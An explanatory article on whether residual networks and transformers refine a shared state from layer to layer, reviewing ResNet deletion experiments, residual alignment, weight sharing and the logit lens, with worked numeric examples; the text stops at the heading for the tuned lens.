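# Residual networks as iterated refinement, and what activation trajectories reveal about a model

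## What does it mean to say that a residual network refines a shared state?

A residual network is a neural network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Image classifiers adopted the design in 2015, and the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has used it since 2017. Because the blocks build up the result through successive additions, researchers often describe the computation as iterative refinement, in which early blocks produce a rough version of the result and later blocks improve it. That later blocks improve the result is a hypothesis about trained networks, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that the architecture works by addition.

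### Layers, states and residual blocks

A neural network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights, then usually applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to produce another vector. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the network's activations, and the vector at a given depth is the network's state at that depth. A state with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so it has a length, a direction and a distance from any other state.

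In principle, adding layers to a network should never make it fit its training data worse, since the extra layers could simply learn to copy their input. In practice it does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on the ImageNet photograph collection and found that the deeper one made more errors, 28.54% against 27.94%. It also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Their remedy was to let the layers compute only the difference between the desired output H(h) and the input h. A skip connection carries the input around the layers and adds it back:

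h becomes h + F(h), where F(h) = H(h) − h

A group of layers with a skip connection is a residual block, and the vector F(h) that it adds to its input h is its update. If a block should ideally leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had a lower error than the 18-layer one (25.03% against 27.88%), the reverse of the result without them.

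Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) introduced a close relative earlier the same year in *Highway Networks*. They borrowed the learned gate from the LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell, and let each layer output H(h)·T(h) + h·(1 − T(h)). The gate T lies between 0 and 1. The layer copies its input when T is near 0 and replaces it with H(h) when T is near 1. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out that setting F(h) = T(h)·(H(h) − h) turns the residual formula into the highway formula. A residual block can therefore do everything a highway layer can, including replacing its input completely.

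Stacking blocks gives a recursion that is easy to unroll. With h₀ as the input, h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) and h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁). After n blocks:

hₙ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

The final state is the input plus the sum of all updates. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derives this sum and uses it to explain why such networks train well. The derivative of the final state with respect to an early one contains a constant 1, so the training signal reaches early blocks without passing through every weight in between. According to the paper, the sum is exact only if nothing alters the state after each addition and the state's dimensions stay the same. The original ResNet breaks the first condition by applying a ReLU after the addition, and convolutional ResNets break the second by changing the dimensions a few times. The sum therefore holds strictly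 only within a stage, which is a run of blocks between two such changes in dimensions.

### The residual stream of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each. It then maintains one state per token position. Each transformer layer contains two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), and both are residual blocks. Attention computes its update from the states at several positions, and so moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector the residual stream. It describes a stream that does no processing itself, which every sublayer "reads" from by a linear projection and "writes" to by adding a vector.

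The position of normalisation matters here. Layer normalisation takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. There are two common places to put it:

- post-norm: h becomes Norm(h + F(h))
- pre-norm: h becomes h + F(Norm(h))

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared post-norm and pre-norm transformers. The original transformer was post-norm, and it trained badly unless the learning rate began very low and rose gradually. On a German-to-English translation task, it scored 8.45 BLEU without this warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models reached comparable results with no warm-up. Post-norm rescales the whole stream after each addition, so every later normalisation alters an early update. Pre-norm does not rescale the stream, so the final state is exactly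 the unrolled sum of the embedding and all the updates.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes how a pre-norm layer normalises the stream, runs attention on the normalised values and adds the result to the stream, then does the same with the MLP. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

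Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so one can split a token's logit into a share from each update. But these shares are not independent of each other, because the last normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole final state. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explicitly leaves normalisation out of its equations for simplicity. This omission is common in the field.

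### Four claims behind one formula

When people say that a residual network refines a shared state, they may mean any of the following:

1. Additive updates: each block adds a vector to the state.
2. Shared format: a direction in the space means the same at different layers, so that one readout works at many of them.
3. Progressive refinement: successive states come closer to the final answer.
4. Repeated operation: successive blocks compute nearly the same function.

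Residual updates are additive by construction, but the other parts of the refinement claim depend on the trained weights. The literature often moves directly from the formula to those other parts. Zhang and colleagues describe a shared memory state that the blocks iteratively update. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) relies on the residual-stream picture to treat all components as operating within one representation space. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives the unrolled sum under the heading of iterative refinement and concludes that "individual layers do not transform the entire state".

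The additive form of a residual block does not by itself imply refinement. Any function g that maps vectors to vectors of the same size can be written as g(h) = h + (g(h) − h), which is a residual block with update g(h) − h, even if g changes its input drastically. A real block has limited capacity and may be unable to learn a particular g, but the addition does not cause that limit. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a similar point about networks without skip connections, whose states are also weighted sums of their layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others.

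Suppose a block rotates every two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees, so that the state (1,0) becomes (0,1). The block adds the update (−1,1), which has length √2, about 1.41, while the original state has length 1. This addition completely replaces the old state with a perpendicular one.

Stacking copies of this block shows that the remaining claims need not all hold together. Repeated operation holds exactly, since every copy computes the same function. Shared format fails, because a readout of the first coordinate gives 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 from the input through the fourth block. Progressive refinement depends on where the stack ends. With two blocks, the state moves steadily closer to its final value of (−1, 0), and the distance falls from 2 to 1.41 to 0. With four blocks, the final state is the same as the input, so the state moves away from it before returning.

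Other combinations are just as easy to build. If the answer is (1,1) and the network starts at (0,0), one block can supply the first coordinate and the next block the second. The state then approaches the answer in a fixed format, but the two blocks do different jobs. If the answer is the single number 1 and the successive states are 0, 3 and 1, the format is also fixed, but the first step moves the state away from the answer.

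Small updates can still add up to a large change in the state. He et al. (2015) found that the learned residual functions generally had small responses, and a small update does limit what one block can do. An update half as long as the state, for example, can turn it by at most 30 degrees. But twelve blocks that each turn the state by 7.5 degrees can complete a quarter turn, and each needs an update only 13% as long as the state. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work which found that neighbouring states are almost linearly related, but this doesn't rule out a large change either, because a rotation is a linear map.

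*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports that in trained 12-layer transformers of about 125 million parameters, the directions that hold concepts turn together from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted to the token states and not to the concepts, accounted for 93% of the concepts' movement. Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted into the stream partway through the network, and seven of eight runs still reached ordinary quality. These are small models from one research project, but they show that a transformer can work well without a constant format.

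The best argument for a shared format is that the value stored along a given direction stays the same unless a later block adds something along that direction. Elhage and colleagues accordingly write that information persists unless some layer deletes it. Skip connections plausibly make such persistence easy to learn, but a trained model may not rely on it. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some neurons and attention heads delete earlier content by writing its negative.

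The architecture gives even less reason to expect progressive refinement. Ordinary training compares only the final output with the correct answer, as *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (2026) points out. Earlier layers are updated with gradients computed from that comparison by the chain rule, and no term in the objective rewards an intermediate state for being close to the answer.

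Greff and colleagues gave the refinement reading its first full statement and were more careful than many who followed. They applied it only to blocks within a stage and proposed a testable condition: at every block, the difference between a feature's value and its value at the end of the stage should average zero over the data. This holds only if each block's updates average zero, which the additive formula alone does not ensure. But meeting the condition does not guarantee that the blocks share a format. If the rotating blocks receive the inputs (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) in equal numbers, every average is zero, although the coordinates keep exchanging their contents.

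### Adding without independence

Later updates can depend on earlier ones, although the unrolled sum can make them look separate. The second update is F₂(h₁), and h₁ already contains the first. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) defines two layers as computing independently if the later one would produce the same update whatever the earlier one did, and as coordinating if the earlier result changes the later update. In the rotating stack, the second block adds (−1,−1) to the state (0,1), but without the first block it would have added (−1,1). The difference, (0,−2), arises only because the two blocks act in sequence.

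Adding a vector v to the state at one layer does not simply add v to the final state, because every later block receives a changed input and recomputes its update through nonlinear functions. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that experiments must show whether a readout such as the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate states, is reliable.

The distinction between independence and refinement is also easy to confuse with the one between two competing hypotheses in interpretability research. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, contrasts an iterative inference hypothesis, in which layers refine the representation step by step, with a circuit hypothesis, in which particular components perform specialised roles along distinct pathways. Both hypotheses are compatible with the additive formula, and a network could do some of each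 at different depths.

### Two trajectories

A transformer processing a text produces a grid of states, with one row for each layer and one column for each token position. A layer trajectory is one column of this grid, the states of a single token position from the first layer to the last. Each step in the trajectory is the update that a layer adds. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) analyses these steps directly. It also notes that states grow longer with depth, so a raw comparison between distant layers partly measures that growth.

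A token trajectory follows one row, the states at a fixed layer as the model reads or writes successive tokens. No skip connection joins these states, so the state at the tenth token is not the state at the ninth plus an update. Any influence between them passes through attention at earlier layers. Progressive refinement is a claim about layer trajectories, so a smooth token trajectory would not support it.

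### Basic measures

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Csordás and colleagues compute it between each update and the state it is added to. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is there, a negative value that it erases it, and a value near zero that it writes something new. For the quarter turn, the value is −0.71, which reflects the erasure but not the new content, a weakness they acknowledge.

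A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a verb, from a state. If it succeeds, the state contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers often train a new probe at every layer, but good scores then don't show that the layers share a format, since each probe can adapt to its own layer. The test for a shared format is to train a probe at one layer and apply it unchanged at another.

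Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of P's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. It is useful for comparing a prediction decoded from an intermediate state with the model's final prediction.

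The Jacobian of a block is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. For a residual block, it equals the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures how strongly a block disturbs what passes through it by dividing the size of F's Jacobian by the size of the block's Jacobian. The ratio is 0 for a block that copies its input and 1.41 for the quarter turn.

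These quantities describe a network that runs undisturbed. A causal intervention changes an internal state to measure the effect. For example, Csordás and colleagues skip a layer by passing its input straight to the next one, then measure how much each later update and the output probabilities change. A probe may find information that the model never uses, and only an intervention of this sort can show whether the model uses it.

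## Do image-classifying residual networks refine one representation?

Researchers first tested the refinement idea on image classifiers, mostly with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The debate began in 2016 with a causal intervention that removed whole blocks from a trained network.

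### Deleting and shuffling blocks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks in the ordinary way, then deleted one block at a time without retraining, replacing h + F(h) with h. They also deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, a convolutional design without skip connections. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance, but deleting most ResNet blocks had no noticeable effect. The exceptions were the few blocks that change the state's dimensions, and deleting one of those reduced accuracy only modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

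When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly with the number removed. They describe the drop in performance as slight for up to ten blocks and severe at twenty. "Slight" understates the drop at ten blocks, because removing that many, less than a fifth of the total, left an error of about 20%, compared with about 6% for a full network of this size.

In a last experiment, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks with matching dimensions. This put some late transformations before early ones, an order the network was never trained on. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

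A VGG layer receives only the previous layer's output, so deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it was not trained on. When a ResNet block is deleted, the next block still receives the running state, minus one update. If the updates are small, the change is small too, whether the blocks all refine the same features or each add something different. A ResNet's tolerance of a single deletion is therefore consistent with several accounts of what the blocks do. The shuffling result is more informative because it suggests that many blocks can work on states from other depths.

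### The ensemble reading

Veit and colleagues explained their results by counting paths. At each block, data can pass through F or go around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them, and deleting ten of 54 still leaves 2⁴⁴. VGG has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, loses accuracy gradually as members are removed. Veit and colleagues saw the same gradual decline in ResNets, though they grant that a ResNet is not strictly an ensemble.

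They also measured how much paths of each length contribute to the gradient during training. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To isolate a path of length k, they sent the gradient backwards through k randomly chosen blocks and used only the skip connections of the rest. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for ordinary training.

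That is good evidence about how the training signal reaches early blocks, but weaker evidence about the computation in a finished network, where every block runs on the combined output of all the blocks before it. If the blocks were linear, the output would be the sum of one term per path. Real blocks are nonlinear, so the paths do not make separate contributions that add up to the output. Suppose the input is 1, the first block's update is F₁(h) = −2h, and the second's is F₂(h) = ReLU(h). The first block changes the state to −1, the second adds 0, and the output is −1. The four separate paths give 1, −2, F₂(1) = 1 and F₂(−2) = 0, which add up to 0. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) raised an early objection to the exponential count, arguing that ResNets assemble only a linearly growing number of sub-networks.

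Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, applied the ensemble reading by building shallower networks in which each block adds several updates computed in parallel. A 14-layer network with ten parallel branches per block and 1.7 million parameters had a CIFAR-10 error of 6.42%, close to the 6.61% and 6.37% of two 110-layer ResNets. Extra width compensated less well in an 8-layer network with 23 branches per block, which had an error of 7.37%. These results show that width can replace much of the depth on this task, but not how a 110-layer network uses its depth, because the shallower networks were trained separately.

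*On residual network depth* (2025) still treats the ensemble reading as a pivotal contribution. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) focuses on the interactions between blocks rather than the number of paths. It treats the output as a function of which blocks are switched on, and examines whether the updates and their interactions form sparse units that depend on the input. In the two-block example, the output is 1 with both blocks off, −1 with only the first on, and 2 with only the second on. If their effects were independent, switching on both would give 0. The actual output is −1, so the interaction is the difference, −1.

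### Refinement within a stage

Greff and colleagues pointed out that the ensemble reading also does not explain how a block can still work when its input is altered. They proposed that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. Deleting one block makes the estimate worse, but the next block still receives the same kind of input. Shuffling the blocks does limited harm for the same reason. A new level of representation begins only where the dimensions change, which fits the finding that deleting the blocks at those points does more damage.

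In symbols, their zero-average condition makes each aₖ, the value of a feature after block k, an unbiased estimate of A, the value that the feature approaches over the stage:

E[aₖ − A] = 0 for every block k

E is the average over images. Subtracting one block's condition from the next block's gives E[F] = 0, so each update averages to zero.

Greff and colleagues present this as a derivation of the residual network. But any function can be written as its input plus a residual, so the condition adds only the requirement that the residual average to zero. A zero average does not guarantee the condition, because it only keeps the mean error constant across the stage. The mean error must also be zero at some block for the condition to hold.

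Their derivation of the highway network is more informative because it gives each layer a specific role, which is to reduce the variance of an estimate. Suppose a layer has an old estimate of A and computes a new one, H. The best unbiased linear combination of the two has weights that sum to 1, which gives the highway formula. When the two errors are independent, the weight on H is the old error's variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the old estimate has error variance 4 and the new one has error variance 1, H gets a weight of 0.8.

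Greff and colleagues passed 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a 50-layer ResNet and computed the mean and standard deviation of aₖ − A at each block. In the first three of the network's four stages, the mean stayed close to zero. The standard deviation fell from block to block, which they took as a sign of convergence. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the states underestimated the final values. They suggested that this reflected a weak link in the architecture, but by their own criterion the refinement account fails in this stage, the one nearest the output.

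The results in the other three stages are weaker evidence than they look. The paper defines A as an unknown value and never states what value the measurement used for it. The obvious substitute is the feature's value at the end of the stage, but with that choice a process with no target produces the same pattern. For example, suppose a feature starts at 0 and receives four independent random updates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If A is the value where this random walk stops, the error at each step is determined by the remaining updates, so its mean is always zero and its variance falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

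A sharper test would use another of the theory's claims, that the first block in a stage already provides a rough estimate. In the random walk, the state after one update correlates only 0.5 with A and accounts for a quarter of its variance. A useful first estimate should correlate with A much more strongly.

The zero means may also simply result from batch normalisation. Each residual branch in this ResNet ends with this step, which sets a feature's average over a batch of images to a learned value. Greff and colleagues suggested that this could push a network towards iterative estimation. They trained a ResNet without batch normalisation and found that it fitted the training data better but generalised worse. The share of validation images whose correct class was missing from its top five guesses rose from 7.17% to 9.40%. They concluded that iterative estimation could not easily explain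 the benefit of batch normalisation. Measuring aₖ − A in the network without normalisation would have shown whether the zero means depend on it.

Individual features provide some evidence of refinement. Greff and colleagues reproduce pictures of one filter over three blocks of a stage. Of the nine image patches that activate it most in the first block, six show shiny highlights and three show light sources. By the later blocks, eight of the nine show highlights, so the filter seems to become more selective for them.

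Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found more mixed results in a smaller network. Some channels carry their input feature through a block unchanged, others replace it with the block's feature, and the rest combine the two. Many of the mixtures combine smaller and larger versions of the same feature, so the channel responds to both sizes. This mixing could be called refinement, but an overwritten channel loses its earlier meaning. Overwriting contradicts Greff and colleagues' account if it occurs inside a stage, but it is expected in blocks where the dimensions change. The methods section of *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) shows that the comparison includes those blocks too.

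### Updates and the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the unknown A with a target outside the stage. The loss is the number that training minimises, and it measures how badly the network's prediction misses the correct class. Let L(h) be the loss when the final classifier reads the state h, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A Taylor expansion of one block gives:

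L(h + F(h)) = L(h) + F(h)·g + terms of order |F(h)|²

Applying it to every block from i to the end gives:

L(hₙ) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Fᵢ(hᵢ)·gᵢ + … + Fₙ₋₁(hₙ₋₁)·gₙ₋₁

Here each F is the update added to the state in brackets. Training lowers the left-hand side, which it can do by making the dot products on the right negative. Each update then points against the gradient, much like a step of gradient descent on the state rather than the weights.

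The argument shows only a tendency. Training needs the whole sum to fall, so one block can raise the loss if others make up for it. The expansion also assumes that updates are small and that the final classifier can use intermediate states, which is already a form of shared format. To see why update size matters, suppose the state is a single number, the correct value is 1, and the loss is (h − 1)²/2. At h = 0, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is −1. An update of 3 has the right sign, giving a dot product of −3, but it overshoots and raises the loss to 2. An update of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.405, close to the 0.4 that the first-order term predicts.

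Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in four kinds of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100. The cosine was negative for all blocks, and more strongly so for later ones. For the last block of a 110-layer ResNet it was around −0.1. This is well beyond chance, because the state in that network's final stage has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Still, only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the cosine does not explain the rest.

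Two of the four designs have no convolution layers between stages to change the dimensions. In these, the first few blocks made large changes, with updates up to twice as long as the state, and deleting the first block ruined accuracy. Later blocks made much smaller changes, and most could be deleted with little effect on accuracy. In the standard and wide ResNets, where convolutions between stages do some of the transforming, the early blocks made milder changes and deleting them did little harm. Veit and colleagues' deletion results thus depend partly on the architecture. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that ResNets both build new representations, early or between stages, and refine them later.

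Their most direct evidence for progressive refinement came from attaching the classifier after each block of the last stage, which showed accuracy rising gradually from block to block. The final blocks mostly affected borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. When an image was borderline after one block, the next block often corrected it. But the loss increased on images that the network already classified correctly, and on the test set the overall loss rose after the last block.

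### Running a block again, and sharing its weights

If the last block performs a general refinement step, applying it more times should keep improving the answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of the 110-layer ResNet 20 additional times, scaling down its output because the activations otherwise exploded. The training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. However, only 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline on average, so the gain was about five images, and the test loss increased. The experiment shows that the block can be repeated without breaking down when its output is scaled, but it is weak evidence that the block learned a general refinement step.

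Sharing weights during training is a stronger test of whether blocks can repeat one operation. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) reported that a ResNet with the same weights in every layer performs similarly to an ordinary one, with far fewer parameters. Jastrzębski and colleagues disagreed, noting that this work compared shallow ResNets with shared networks that had more blocks. They trained a 110-layer ResNet in which, within each stage, all blocks from the fifth onwards shared weights. It did worse on validation images than an ordinary 38-layer ResNet with about as many parameters. Sharing weights also made the activations explode at the start of training.

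Their repair was to give every repetition its own batch normalisation, with separate statistics and a separate learned scale and shift, and to start the scales at 0.1. The test errors are averages over four runs:

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, ordinary | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
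| 146 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, ordinary | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

Sharing weights improved on the 38-layer network by up to 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but the gain shrank as the shared network grew deeper. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer shared network did slightly worse than the 38-layer network, and only deeper shared networks did better. None of the shared networks matched the ordinary 110-layer ResNet. Because the repeated blocks are normalised separately, they don't compute exactly the same function. The later blocks are similar enough to share most of their weights, but their differences still improve the network's performance.

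### Residual Alignment

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, compared the blocks of a trained ResNet more directly, through the Jacobian of each block's update. A singular value decomposition describes such a matrix by a set of perpendicular input directions, an output direction for each, and a factor, the singular value, by which the matrix stretches that input. The largest values show where small changes in the state affect the update most. Li and Papyan report four regularities:

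- RA1: the states of one image lie at equal distances along a straight line.
- RA2: the top input and output directions match each other, and they match across blocks.
- RA3: in fully connected ResNets, each Jacobian has at most as many significant directions as there are classes.
- RA4: the top singular value falls in proportion to 1/depth.

The other three regularities together produce the straight line. In the simplest case, there are two classes, every block acts on a single direction, and the linear approximation is exact. If block i has singular value 1/i, it multiplies the state's component along that direction by 1 + 1/i. The factors are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, so a component that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 3, then 4. The rest of the state stays the same, so each block moves the state by the same amount. With a constant singular value of 1/2, the component would grow as 1, 1.5, 2.25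 and 3.375, in ever longer steps.

Alignment was absent before training and emerged during it. When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections, alignment did not appear. They used 8 blocks for this control because 16-block networks failed to train without skip connections. Randomly skipping blocks during training made the alignment stronger. These results are the best evidence so far that training with skip connections leads blocks to work in a common direction.

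But these regularities were found under unusual conditions. They hold for training images, and Li and Papyan note that other data may behave differently. At the boundary between classes, for instance, they saw exponential growth instead of RA4. Their mathematical model of training also describes that boundary, so it yields alignment with equal singular values but not the 1/depth rule. They set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 0.1 for convolutional networks and 0.01 or 0.05 for fully connected ones, whereas Abdi and Nahavandi used 0.0001. Li and Papyan acknowledge that strong weight decay strengthens the effect. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a dependence. It proves that deep linear ResNets trained with this kind of penalty favour low-rank transformations, and notes that the preference may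 differ without one.

Li and Papyan's networks have modest accuracies, although the paper describes them as generalising well. The convolutional models reached 87% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and 55% to 63% on CIFAR-100, while Jastrzębski and colleagues' ordinary 110-layer ResNet reached about 94% and 72%. The clearest example of the 1/depth rule comes from a fully connected network with 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It remains open whether the regularities are as clean in a competitive classifier trained with ordinary weight decay.

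Even where alignment holds, it is a particular kind of refinement, in which the later blocks seem to strengthen a decision and rarely correct it. Li and Papyan compare the network to a set of conveyor belts, one per class, that carry images at constant speed. An image that gets onto the wrong belt in the early layers stays on it. This picture fits the small number of borderline images that Jastrzębski and colleagues found.

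### A shared format without convergence

Equal steps also differ from those of an iterative method in mathematics, which shrink as the method nears the solution. Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) tested for this difference in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* Their example task is to recover a number z from x = 1.5z. An iterative method starts with x as its guess and repeatedly subtracts 0.3 times the prediction error. If z is 2, the guesses are 3, 2.55, 2.30 and so on. The error shrinks by 45% at each step, so additional steps can only help.

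A small ResNet trained on a two-number version of the task also arrived at the right answer. The final readout gave sensible estimates when applied to its intermediate states, and deleting its fourth block did little harm. But when Lippl and colleagues kept applying its last block, the estimate moved away from the answer. The same happened in a network that used identical weights in every block, so both networks had learned to reach the answer after a fixed number of steps.

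Lippl and colleagues found the same lack of convergence in larger ResNets trained on standard image tasks. They then pushed the networks towards iteration. Making the blocks' weights more alike did not improve accuracy or reduce the number of training images needed. Forcing convergence, by limiting how much a change in the state can alter the update, made accuracy worse. They concluded that the ordinary networks are accurate partly because they don't converge. The result covers only the tasks they tried, which included overlapping digits, where one might expect repeated processing to help.

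Recent work has studied the same question in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that their layers fall into a few contiguous phases, with similar states within each phase. It then trained substitutes that repeat one block throughout each phase. A substitute for DINOv2 with two such blocks kept 96% of the original's linear-probe accuracy, and one with three kept 98%. These results are much better than those of naive sharing in ResNets. The phases resemble Greff and colleagues' stages, although no change of dimensions marks the boundaries between them.

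The substitutes were trained to imitate the original model's intermediate states, so their success does not show that the original blocks are interchangeable. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) also points out that they still need several distinct blocks and perform worse than the model they copy. It argues that accuracy requires some computation specific to each depth, and therefore proposes a single block whose weights vary with depth. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies the stricter case of running one unchanged block at every step.

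## Does a language model refine its prediction from layer to layer?

When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached a ResNet's final classifier to earlier blocks of the last stage, accuracy rose from block to block. The same test works at every layer of a transformer, because its states all have the same dimensions. The result is more detailed, since the model's final step scores every token in the vocabulary rather than ten classes. Researchers call a method for turning an intermediate state into these scores a lens. The first lens reused the model's final step unchanged. Later ones transform the state before reading it, which makes the readings more plausible but harder to interpret.

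### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the state hₗ after layer l at one token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to hₗ.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. Apply the softmax.

The second and third steps give the formula:

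LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) W_U

In a pre-norm transformer, the final state is hₗ plus the updates of all later layers. The logit lens leaves those updates out, so it gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. After the last layer, there are no more updates to leave out, so this prediction equals the model's output.

nostalgebraist applied it to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The text was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. In the earliest layers the top token was sometimes nonsense. Further up it tended to be the right part of speech, and then a sensible guess. After "an aut", an early reading completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the reading was "million" for a while, before the model settled on a comma. The correct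 continuation was "billion", so the layers converged on the model's own answer, which was wrong. By the middle layers, the token that the model would finally choose was usually among the leading candidates, though not always first.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so the lens decodes a raw embedding as the input token. After a single layer, the decoded tokens already looked more like the model's final output than like the input. nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately converts its input into a rough prediction instead of preserving it.

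One example didn't fit steady refinement. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The repetition made "plasma" easy to predict, and GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word appeared only in the very last layers. The model must have stored the word in a form that the lens did not show.

Two readers then pointed out a flaw in the evidence for discarded input. nostalgebraist had measured KL(final ‖ layer), the divergence of each layer's reading from the final prediction, which becomes very large whenever the reading gives almost no probability to a token that the final prediction favours. Suppose there are two tokens, and the final prediction gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%. If the reading of the raw embedding puts all but a millionth of its probability on the first token, its divergence is 12.1. An even split, which contains no information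 about the output, has a divergence of 0.37. Moving from the first reading to the second therefore looks like large progress towards the final prediction, even though the reading has only become less certain.

In an addendum, nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead. It still jumped at the first layer, but by far less. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, and the first "plasma" in the text stayed unusually visible through the layers, which may have let a later position copy it. The claim that the model discards its input was therefore too strong, though the model does change the input quickly.

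### Why intermediate states are readable at all

A model could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the state at every layer and compensating for the rotation in the next, but its intermediate readings would be meaningless. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training does not produce such a model.

First, the skip connection makes it easy for a block to leave the state unchanged, so the model will tend to keep its coordinates unless changing them helps.

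The second is weight decay, whose penalty grows with the square of a weight, so the total penalty is smaller when several layers share a change. One change of size 1 has a penalty of 1, but four changes of size 1/4 have a total penalty of 4 × 1/16, or 1/4. This favours many small steps over one large one. The penalty is only loosely linked to the size of the updates, because it applies to the weights and not to the updates themselves.

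Both reasons describe tendencies, and nostalgebraist acknowledged that neither explains the abrupt change at the first layer. Oskin also found concepts that rotate in small transformers, which shows that trained models can drift out of their original coordinates. The logit lens is still popular because it needs no training. Csordás and colleagues have used it to compare early and late layers, and other researchers have tried lenses on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV.

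### The tuned lens

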